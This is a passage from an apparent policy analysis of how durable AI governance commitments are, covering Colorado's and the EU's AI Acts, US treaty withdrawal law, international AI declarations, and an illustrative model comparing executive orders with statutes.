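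Colorado's legislators had until February 1, 2026, to revise the state's AI Act before it took effect. They couldn't agree on a revision, so in August 2025 they delayed the effective date to June 30, 2026. xAI sued in April 2026, partly because it feared that another attempt at revision would come too late. After the Justice Department joined the case, the state agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

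Colorado replaced the original act in May, before it was due to start, so the court never had to decide whether it was constitutional (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026, in *Between Niti and Nyaya*). The new law drops the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and starts in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). No company ever had to comply with the original duties, which had been law for two years.

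It is hard to say how much Trump's order contributed to the repeal of Colorado's AI act. The order named no other state law (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)), and the federal intervention added to the pressure. But the governor and local technology companies had wanted changes since 2024, and the 2025 delay came before the order. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers throughout, so the party that made the commitment also reversed it. In July 2026, federal officials were still using the repealed act as an example in a proposal against state AI laws, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

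### The European Union

More bodies can block changes to the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, than to any American state law. The European Commission must propose an amendment, and the European Parliament and at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must approve it. The EU still postponed a central part of the act in 2026, through an amending regulation the Commission had proposed in November 2025. Industry had complained about the cost, and the technical standards that companies needed for compliance weren't ready.

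| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| The same duties for models already on the market by August 2025 | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
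| Duties on high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The unchanged rows matter most for advanced AI. Every provider of a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. The act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. In May 2026, CSIS counted about 18 models above the threshold and three above the American one. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

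EU law also has the closest surviving equivalent of the early warning that Biden's order required. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. American companies that plan to sell a model in Europe may therefore have to tell the Commission about a training run that they no longer have to report to the US government. These notices don't help US officials much, and a company could avoid the duty by keeping a model out of the European market.

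In both Colorado and the EU, legislators postponed duties that had not yet started. SB 53 and the EU's duties on general-purpose models were already in force, and their dates have not changed. These are only a few cases, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Before a law starts, companies can still hope to avoid the cost of complying, so they lobby hard. Afterwards, they have already paid much of that cost, and some would rather their competitors paid it too. If so, a long delay before a law takes effect makes it less durable, even if the delay helped it to pass.

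The EU's rules on general-purpose models face pressure from the Trump administration, which objects to European regulation of American technology and has told CAISI to resist it. The administration can't repeal an EU regulation, but it can offer things Europe wants, such as lower tariffs, or threaten to withhold them. The Commission could respond by enforcing the AI Act leniently, which would not require a vote.

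### Canada's missing statute

A government that skips executive action and goes straight to a statute can also fail, as Canada did when it tried this for private companies. In June 2022 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with heavy fines for the worst offences. Critics complained that it left the most important definitions to later regulations, and the government proposed long amendments while a committee was studying the bill.

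The Canadian bill lapsed while still in committee on January 6, 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and the parliamentary session ended. It had imposed no duties in the two and a half years since its introduction. Order 14110, which Trump revoked two weeks later, had at least put its reporting duties into effect for about a year.

In 2019, Canada's Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that manages the public service, issued an executive directive on automated decisions without a vote in Parliament. Before a federal department uses software to make or support decisions about people, it must assess the likely impact and publish the result. Decisions with more serious effects need more human involvement. The directive stayed in force after a change of prime minister, but both prime ministers were Liberals, so no hostile government has tested it. It covers only the government's own systems,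 and companies developing frontier models in Canada had only voluntary commitments.

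## Treaties and political agreements between states

Laws in California or Europe do not apply to a Chinese developer that sells nothing there, so some plans for managing advanced AI rely on agreements between governments. An international agreement is not necessarily more durable than an executive order, even if the Senate has approved it. US presidents have left several such agreements on their own authority, and nearly all the agreements on AI so far are political statements that a government can drop without notice.

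### Four kinds of agreement

Under the Constitution, the president can make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present consent. The US also makes binding agreements without that vote, called executive agreements (Mulligan, *International Law and Agreements*, 2018). For trade agreements, presidents have usually sought a simple majority in each house of Congress (Congressional Research Service, 2016). A president can make other executive agreements alone, under the powers of the office or existing statutes and treaties.

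All of these bind the US under international law, unlike a political agreement.

| Form | Who can make it | Who can end it | Notice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, with two-thirds of the senators present | In practice the president alone, though Congress has forbidden this for NATO | Set by the treaty, often six months or a year | The INF Treaty on missiles |
| Agreement approved by both houses | The president, with a majority in each house | Disputed; presidents claim they can give notice alone, but only Congress can repeal the statute that carries out the agreement | Set by the agreement, usually six months for trade | The trade agreement with Canada and Mexico |
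| Executive agreement made by the president alone | The president | The president | Set by the agreement | The Paris climate agreement |
| Political agreement | The president, or an official acting for the president | The president | None, unless the parties promise it | The Iran nuclear deal |

If a treaty has no exit clause, international law presumes that a country may not leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A country that leaves on either ground must give at least 12 months' notice. Most modern treaties have an exit clause, so the main question in the US is who may use it.

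### Why ratification doesn't settle the matter

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how presidents came to withdraw from treaties on their own. In 1798 Congress ended four treaties with France by statute. During the 19th century presidents generally left treaties with the approval of Congress or the Senate. In 1899 President William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without asking either, and over the next century unilateral withdrawal became the norm. Most of these exits were uncontroversial, as Curtis Bradley and Laurence Helfer note in *Treaty Exit in the United States* (2017).

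The legal argument over whether a president can withdraw from a treaty unilaterally depends on which of two analogies is better. Defenders of presidential power compare withdrawal to dismissing an official. The Senate must confirm senior officials, but the president can usually dismiss them without its consent. Critics compare a treaty to a statute, because the Constitution makes both the supreme law of the land, and a president can't repeal a statute alone. Defenders reply that the Supremacy Clause was meant to put treaties and statutes above state law, and did not make the two alike in every respect.

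In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court left open whether a president can end a treaty without Congress's approval. President Jimmy Carter had given Taiwan a year's notice that the US was ending their 1954 defence treaty, as he established diplomatic relations with mainland China. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge held that Carter needed Congress's approval, and an appeals court held that he didn't. The Supreme Court threw out the appeals court's ruling and ordered the case dismissed, so the treaty ended.

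The justices gave different reasons. Four of them thought the dispute was a political question, which the president and Congress should settle. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case had come too early, since Congress had taken no formal action against Carter's decision. He wrote that the Court would have had a duty to decide the case if Congress had done so.

*Goldwater* did not establish that Carter was right, though presidents have since acted much as if it had. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* that the usual view rests on the "thin reed" of practice since that case. Koh would require roughly the same approval for leaving an agreement as for joining it. That rule would make treaties far more durable, but courts have avoided the question. In 2002, a federal judge dismissed a suit that 32 House members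 had brought over the ABM Treaty.

### What presidents have left

The table lists the best-known US withdrawals of this century from agreements on arms, climate and nuclear energy.

| Agreement | Form | Notice required | US gave notice | US left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Treaty | Six months | December 13, 2001 | June 13, 2002 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political agreement | None | None | May 8, 2018 |
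| INF Treaty, 1987 | Treaty | Six months | February 2, 2019 | August 2, 2019 |
| Paris Agreement, first exit | Executive agreement | One year, and none allowed in the first three years | November 4, 2019 | November 4, 2020 |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Treaty | Six months | May 22, 2020 | November 22, 2020 |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | Executive agreement | One year | January 27, 2025 | January 27, 2026 |

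The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences so that neither side could hope to start a nuclear war and survive the retaliation. The Senate had approved it by 88 votes to 2. President George W. Bush ended it alone because he wanted defences against smaller hostile states. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw if it judged that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The day after the US withdrew, Russia abandoned START II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that had never come into force.

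The Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by 93 votes to 5. The treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Trump withdrew the US from it because the US had concluded that Russia was deploying a banned missile. The ABM Treaty failed differently, because the US left it without accusing Russia of a serious violation.

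Under the Open Skies Treaty, members could fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Congress tried to slow a withdrawal by requiring the president to tell it 120 days before notifying the other members. Brookings' *Congress's control over treaties* recounts that Trump ignored the requirement and that the Justice Department argued it was unconstitutional. If Trump had told Congress on May 22, 2020, and waited the 120 days, the six months' notice would have run until March 2021, and President Biden could have cancelled the withdrawal after taking office. Instead, Biden inherited a completed withdrawal and decided not to rejoin.

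President Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, which he would almost certainly have lost. Trump announced in June 2017 that the US would leave, but the agreement's waiting periods delayed its exit until the day after the 2020 election. Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office, so the US was out for only 107 days. Trump began a second withdrawal in January 2025. By then, the three-year ban on giving notice, which had restarted when Biden rejoined, had expired.

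The Iran deal shows how easily a government can leave a political agreement. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. During the talks, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke an agreement Congress had not approved. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with the deal's limit of 3.67%, and was much closer to the level needed for a weapon.

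### The withdrawals of 2026

On January 7, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). It covered 66 organisations and treaties, including the UN's climate convention and climate science panel, according to *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026), a statement by the environmental research group WRI. Trump told agencies to carry out the withdrawals as soon as possible, but the climate convention requires a year's notice, so the US could not complete that exit before January 2027.

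The convention matters more than most of the list because the Senate approved it in 1992 and only its members can join the Paris Agreement. A future president who wanted to return to Paris would have to rejoin the convention first. The law professor Jean Galbraith argues in *Rejoining Treaties* that the Senate's original consent normally stays valid after a withdrawal. If she is right, a president could rejoin the convention without a new vote, and rejoining would be no harder than withdrawing.

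Some other commitments ended in 2026. The US left the World Health Organization on January 22, a year after giving notice. It left with about $260 million in dues unpaid, although a 1948 act of Congress is usually read as making payment a condition of leaving. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5 without either country having to withdraw.

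A government can stop taking part in an international body well before it formally leaves, much as it can stop enforcing a domestic rule that is still on the books. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) found the practical effect of the January memorandum hard to measure because the administration was already disengaging from at least some of the bodies.

### The law against leaving NATO

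Section 1250A of the annual defence act, which Congress passed in December 2023, bars the president from withdrawing from the North Atlantic Treaty without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It appears to be the first statute in which Congress has forbidden a president to leave a treaty unilaterally. The section also forbids spending federal money on a withdrawal and requires the president to notify congressional committees at least 180 days beforehand. The treaty requires a year's notice to the other members. Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who later became Trump's Secretary of State, sponsored the measure.

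The statute strengthens Congress's position because, under Justice Jackson's framework from the steel seizure case, a president who defied it would have the least authority. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) quotes Bradley and another law professor, Jack Goldsmith, who wrote in 2019 that a president's authority to leave a treaty would be "much less certain" if Congress barred it. The Justice Department took the opposite view in its 2020 opinion on the Open Skies Treaty, claiming, apparently for the first time, that the power to leave treaties belongs exclusively to the president. It had not withdrawn that opinion by February 2026.

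The Congressional Research Service thinks a court would now be less likely to call the dispute a political question. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that courts could decide whether a passport statute intruded on the president's foreign affairs powers, because judging whether a statute is constitutional is a court's ordinary work. It later sided with the president on the passports, so Congress might still lose even if a court heard its case.

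Finding someone who can sue may be harder. As with the TikTok law, a plaintiff would need a concrete injury, and a general interest in staying in NATO isn't enough. Individual members of Congress usually fail this test. The House or Senate as a body would have a better chance. An early version of the law included a process for authorising such a suit, but Congress dropped it from the final text. A company might sue instead if it lost business that depended on the laws simplifying military purchases from NATO countries.

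Even if the law held, it would only keep the US formally in the alliance. A president could still bring troops home or cast doubt on whether the US would fight. The treaty lets each member decide what action it "deems necessary" when another is attacked, so a president could offer very little help and remain in the alliance.

### How often countries leave treaties

Because the US cases are prominent, they are a poor guide to how often countries leave treaties. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, built a database of withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, using the records of the United Nations and other bodies.

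| Measure | Helfer's figure |
|---|---|
| Ratifications | 32,021 |
| Withdrawals | 1,547, or about one for every 21 ratifications |
| Treaties concluded after 1945 | 5,416 |
| Treaties that at least one country had left | 191 (3.5%) |
| The same, for treaties from the first five years after the war | 37 of 265 (14%) |

Withdrawal was therefore uncommon but not extraordinary. From 1975 onward, a country left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days. The exits were concentrated in a small number of treaties, and older treaties had lost members more often, perhaps because they had become outdated. When Helfer adjusted for the growing number of ratifications, the rate of withdrawal stayed roughly level or fell slightly.

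Some countries left to gain leverage in bargaining. The US quit UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural body, in 1984 and returned in 2003 after UNESCO addressed its complaints. The US has since left and returned again, and a third departure is due to take effect on December 31, 2026. Helfer's figures leave out threats to withdraw, so they understate how often governments use withdrawal as leverage.

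The 3.5% figure is a weak guide to the durability of arms control treaties. Helfer excluded treaties between two countries, such as the ABM Treaty, and noted that withdrawals from those were much more numerous. The figure also weights a treaty on a technical subject the same as one that limits a great power's weapons. It covers only formal exits, so it omits countries that violated a treaty without leaving it.

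Arms control treaties have a mixed record. Every treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear arsenals has now ended, through withdrawal, expiry or replacement. But the ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years, compared with 448 days for Order 14110. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members and allows withdrawal on three months' notice, but only North Korea has announced that it is leaving.

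No comparable rate exists for AI, since no global treaty limits its development. A treaty to restrict the training of frontier models would probably have more in common with the ABM Treaty than with the average treaty in Helfer's data. It would constrain a few rivals' work on a fast-changing technology that each considers important to its security.

Schmidt, a political scientist who studied treaties registered with the UN, found that after a country left a treaty, the other members ratified fewer agreements with it. Leaving mostly damaged relations with those members, not the country's general reputation. This may not matter to a president who cares little about future agreements with the same countries.

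### Where the AI agreements stand

Measured against these cases, existing agreements on AI are near the weak end of the scale.

| Agreement | Form | US position | Notice needed to leave | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Political | Signed | None | None |
| Seoul statements, May 2024 | Political | Signed | None | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention, September 2024 | Treaty, not in force by late October 2026 | Signed, not ratified | About three months, once in force | Members report to each other |
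| US-China statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Political | One of the two parties | None | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Political | Not a signatory | None | Independent evaluation, partly at developers' discretion |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Probably political | Not settled | Probably none | Independent experts, if members agree |

At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to keep cooperating. In Seoul six months later, the EU and 27 countries signed a ministerial statement promising to work on thresholds for severe risks. China took part in the summit but didn't sign. The signatories had hoped to make progress on the thresholds by the Paris summit of February 2025, where the US and UK refused to sign the final declaration. Neither government had to withdraw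 from the earlier statements, because refusing to sign breached no duty under them.

Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on November 16, 2024, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no text, and each government published its own account of the meeting. In June 2026 Trump rescinded Biden's security framework, which contained a similar rule. That did not necessarily change US nuclear policy or end the understanding with China. But with no text and no notice period, outsiders would have trouble telling if either government had abandoned the understanding. The best reason to expect it to last is that neither country would gain much by giving a machine control of that decision.

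The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the only binding treaty among these. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, is separate from the EU. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the US, the UK, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified the treaty by late October 2026.

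The convention needs five ratifications to come into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU ratified it in May 2026, which counted towards the five but not towards the three, because the EU is not a member. More than two years after the first countries signed, the treaty was still not binding on any signatory.

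The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI leaves governments a lot of room. They must apply its principles to public bodies but can choose how to deal with private companies, and they need not apply it to national security work. The EU has declared that it will meet its duties on companies through the AI Act. The Biden administration signed the convention for the US in September 2024. Signing normally obliges a country not to defeat a treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but a president can end that duty by announcing that the US won't join.

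The Paris Call of November 9, 2026, is more specific than the Bletchley and Seoul statements. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the findings that aren't sensitive. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, and agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also recognised the value of sharing timely information about incidents and agreed to explore whether a new mechanism would help.

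The Paris Call sets no deadlines or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks a means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The published lists of signatories do not include the US, China, Google or Meta.

Even those lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and remains open to more. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. The Dutch copy and the French one, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), call for urgent results on "verification", a word missing from the same sentence in the Canadian copy. For a treaty, one government or organisation keeps the official text and records who has joined. It is unclear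 whether all the signatories of the Paris Call endorsed the same sentence on verification.

Three weeks later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact. He set out four aims in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026): that humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

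Britain plans to seek the compact through the G20, which includes both the US and China. This may give it an advantage over the Paris Call. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both countries' support. But the G20 works by consensus, so a government that dislikes a firm commitment can ask for a vaguer one. G20 declarations also don't bind members, so a country can ignore its commitment after an election.

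### What inspections, notice and mutual benefit add

Verification lets each side keep its promise without trusting the other. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile bases and monitored production sites. The inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled, and the later dispute over Russia's new missile depended on intelligence that the two governments interpreted differently. But verification can't keep a government in an agreement it no longer wants. Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal even though inspectors had found that Iran was complying.

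An AI agreement would be harder to verify than a ban on missiles. Large data centres are difficult to hide because they need so much power and cooling, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or run an ordinary business service. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, and companies and armed forces would be reluctant to let them find out. No existing agreement on AI gives anyone a right to inspect.

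A notice period gives other countries time to respond and can keep a commitment in force past an election. The Paris Agreement's waiting periods added up to four years, the length of a presidential term, so Trump's first withdrawal was in effect only briefly. A six-month notice period would have done little to delay it. But a waiting period doesn't force a government to carry out its commitment in the meantime, and the Trump administration dropped Obama's climate policies long before the US formally left.

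Very strict exit terms can also backfire. Helfer describes a trade-off in which easy exit encourages more countries to join and promise more, but gives them less reason to invest in complying, because their partners may leave. If exit is too hard, governments may refuse to join, or stay in and cheat when complying becomes more burdensome. This is a difficulty for AI, since nobody can predict how burdensome a limit on training would be in five years. One partial remedy is to require a departing country to give its reasons, as the 1997 treaty banning landmines does.

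A treaty is safest when a member would lose something it values by leaving. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would feel less safe if their neighbours built nuclear weapons, so they have a reason to stay even though leaving is easy. The United States lost its reason to stay in the ABM Treaty once President George W. Bush judged missile defence to be more valuable than Russia's restraint. Limits on frontier AI would face the same problem whenever a country thought it had a lead to protect, as Trump thought the United States did when he cancelled the signing of his AI order in May 2026.

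## How much weight a plan can put on a revocable commitment

Governments can undo any commitment on AI, but more durable commitments tend to take longer to make. Anyone planning for advanced AI has to weigh speed against durability, and a short calculation helps with this.

### Expected years of protection

The calculation estimates how many years of working protection a commitment would give on average:

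Expected years of protection = A × the sum, over the years that matter, of F × E

- A is the chance of adoption, meaning that the commitment takes effect at all.
- F is the chance that an adopted commitment is still in force in a given year.
- E is the chance that officials enforce it in that year, if it is in force.
- The years that matter are those in which protection could change the outcome, such as the years when companies train the first models able to do enormous damage.

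The numbers in this example are illustrative. A president signs an order two years before an election. The other party has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 90% chance of revoking the order, so the order survives with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. If officials carry out the order for as long as it is in force, it gives 2 + 4 × 0.55 = 4.2 expected years of protection over the first six years.

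A statute would take effect only after year 2, which leaves four years for it to apply. It then survives with probability 0.95, and officials enforce it with probability 0.8. If Congress is certain to pass it, the statute provides an expected 4 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 3.04 years of enforcement. The order provides more expected years because it covers the first two.

If only years 3 to 6 matter, the order gives 2.2 years. The statute is then the better option if its chance of passing is above 2.2 ÷ 3.04, or about 0.72. The table shows how the comparison changes with different assumptions about the order.

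| Assumption about the order | Order, years 1 to 6 | Order, years 3 to 6 | Chance of passing the statute needs to win in years 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.2 | 2.2 | 0.72 |
| Officials carry it out with probability 0.8 | 3.36 | 1.76 | 0.58 |
| The other party will probably win and has promised to revoke it, so it survives with probability 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| Both parties find it useful, so it survives with probability 0.8 | 5.2 | 3.2 | It can't win |

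A survival chance of 0.55 is much lower than the average for executive orders, but presidents have little reason to revoke most of the orders in that average. The example's assumption of perfect enforcement is too generous. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that verified implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements, though agencies may have met some of the others without leaving a public record. The example also assumes that the president who signed the order keeps it, which Trump's changes of course in 2026 make doubtful.

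How much weight a plan can put on a revocable commitment depends heavily on which years matter, and forecasters disagree about that. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives even odds that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The next presidential inauguration is on January 20, 2029, so on that forecast an order signed now could cover the critical period before the presidency changes hands. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites a simple model from the research organisation METR in which AI can do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. On that forecast, much of the critical period falls in the next president's term.

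### When two commitments fail together

A plan can rely on both an order and a statute, but the second commitment adds less safety than it seems to. In the example, the order fails after the election with probability 0.45. An enacted statute fails with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24, counting non-enforcement as failure. If the failures are independent, both happen with probability 0.45 × 0.24, or about 0.11.

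The two failures probably aren't independent. About four-fifths of the statute's risk in this example comes from non-enforcement, and the president who would revoke the order could also tell officials to ignore the law, as Trump did with TikTok. In the extreme case where the statute fails only when the order does, both fail with probability 0.24, more than twice as often as if they were independent. The order then adds nothing after the election, because the statute works whenever the order does.

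A backup therefore helps most when it would fail for different reasons than the commitment it backs up. Suppose a state law fails with probability 0.3, for reasons unrelated to who is president. Adding it cuts the chance of having no protection from 0.24 to about 0.07, even if the two federal commitments fail together. Real state laws are less independent than that, since a president can sue the state or press Congress to pre-empt its law.

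### Acting by order first

The main argument for starting with an executive order is speed, since Congress is unlikely to pass a complicated law in two weeks. A 2026 forum post, *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, contrasts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took three years to negotiate and two more to implement, with the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days. Its author expects the moment when a president gets serious about superintelligence to feel more like the crisis, with about 15 people making the key decisions.

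Supporters of legislating first can reply that a president in a crisis needs legal powers that already exist. Truman quickly seized the steel mills but lost in court because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A law passed in calmer times could let a president halt a dangerous training run within hours. But this is a reason to start on both legislation and executive action early, since a president may have to act before Congress has passed anything.

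Acting first also lets officials learn. Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model or where to set a threshold, but an agency that runs a testing scheme for two years should have a better idea. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* proposes that Congress set "durable statutory principles" and NIST develop the testing methods, because Congress can't write technical requirements fast enough to keep up with AI.

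This argument works only if officials write down what they learn and share it. A few agencies may be learning a lot from Trump's unpublished framework for testing models, but most legislators and outside researchers can't. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval for a powerful model.

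An order can also serve as a draft for a later law. State legislators reused Order 14110's threshold of 10^26 training operations, and Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* now suggests it to Congress as a starting point for negotiation. Several observers saw Trump's Order 14409 the same way. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden wrote that its voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that the order disclaims mandatory licensing while building the "scaffolding" for it.

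An executive order that serves as a draft for legislation is useful only if Congress acts on it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought the political success of Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws would depend on whether it led to legislation, "something durable and substantive". Gaikwad and colleagues note that Congress has not yet passed a law overriding state AI laws.

### Legislating first

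Durability is part of the case for starting with a statute. In an opinion article, the think tank ORF Middle East (2026) warned that American AI policy made through executive orders could end whenever the White House changed hands, and urged the administration to work with Congress. Another, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI Action Plan needs support from Congress*, called executive plans "short term plays" unless Congress funds and authorises them. The White House seems to have accepted some of this argument. In March 2026 it asked Congress to put its AI policy into law. *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (Tree of Woe, 2026) described this as a request to make the plan permanent.

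A statute's durability matters only if the statute passes. In the example, a statute with a 30% chance of passing gives 0.9 expected years, less than half of what the order gives in years 3 to 6 alone. Most bills need some support from both parties to get through the Senate. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* argues that after the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a ban on state AI laws, any new moratorium would probably have to come with substantive federal rules.

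A second argument is that rules that could decide who builds the most powerful technology in the world need the democratic authority of open debate and a recorded vote. Executive schemes also leave powers to later presidents, whom their designers may not trust. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that favours light regulation, praised Order 14409 for rejecting mandatory licensing. But its *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warned that the order's review process could give "future administrations too much leverage" over developers.

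Presidents are elected too, and an order resting on a statute uses power that Congress chose to delegate. This is a fair reply for a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, if the act covers it. It is a weaker reply for informal pressure on a company to delay a model, because Congress never voted on that kind of pressure.

Companies may also invest more when they expect a rule to last. ORF Middle East argues that the lack of federal regulation makes AI development unpredictable and discourages long-term investment. The same should hold for spending on safety. Securing model weights against foreign intelligence services may take years of work and expensive new buildings, and a company will hesitate to start if the requirement could disappear after the next election.

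But companies will also lobby harder over a rule that is likely to last, and they may get the parts they want first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation specified pre-emption of state laws far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and outside assessors on which the rest of the proposal depends. If Congress passed such a law early, state protections could end immediately while federal officials were still building the replacement.

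The choice between the two approaches is hard only if acting by order makes a statute less likely, for instance because legislators think the president has dealt with the problem. Suppose an order cuts a statute's chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.3, and the statute replaces the order if it passes. Over years 3 to 6, legislating first gives 0.5 × 3.04 = 1.52 expected years in force. Acting by order first gives 0.3 × 3.04 + 0.7 × 2.2 = 2.45, because the order remains if the bill fails. With these numbers, waiting for Congress would be right only if the statute was already more than 72% likely to pass and an order would greatly reduce its chances.

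### When easy reversal is an advantage

So far the calculation has treated every year of protection as good, but early rules on AI may prove useless or harmful. A compute threshold, for example, could miss the dangerous models and burden harmless ones. Gaikwad and colleagues describe what the *International AI Safety Report* calls an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

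The law professor Gersen made the general case for reversible rules in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), arguing that laws with an expiry date bring legislators back to a subject when they know more and make it easier to experiment and adjust. Gersen thought such laws were especially promising where uncertainty dominates, as it does in AI.

Kysar (2011), however, argued in *Lasting Legislation* that expiry dates rarely give legislators more information or flexibility, because legislators can't tell in advance which laws should expire or when. She argued that expiry dates also give interest groups another chance to extract favours at each renewal and make it hard for companies and agencies to plan. She therefore proposed a presumption in favour of laws without an expiry date.

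Expiry dates do end laws in at least some countries. Oxford Law Blogs (2017) summarised a study of temporary laws in Israel, which found that most had expired, although legislators are commonly thought to renew such laws nearly every time. Temporary laws grew from 3.5% of new laws in the first Israeli parliament to 15.4% in the 19th. Congress, however, has nearly always renewed the Defense Production Act, so an American planner can't rely much on either record.

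A second illustrative example shows when reversibility is valuable. Suppose a new rule has a 60% chance of being worth +1 a year and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Over the four years after an election:

- A rule that nobody can remove is worth 4 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.8.
- A rule that the next president removes only if it is harmful is worth 4 × 0.6 = 2.4.
- A rule that the next president keeps with probability 0.55, whether or not it works, is worth 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44.

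Easy reversal triples the rule's value if presidents decide on the evidence, and nearly halves it if they don't. Trump came closer to the second case with Order 14110, since he revoked it before officials had reviewed the work done under it. He later brought back parts of it, so the evidence had some influence, but only after a long gap.

This suggests making the basic duty hard to remove while keeping the details easy to change. A statute could require developers to report large training runs and let an agency update the threshold. The agency could set the threshold so high that no model meets it, so Congress might require the agency to publish its reasons and might allow outsiders to challenge them in court.

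### Plans that depend on the president

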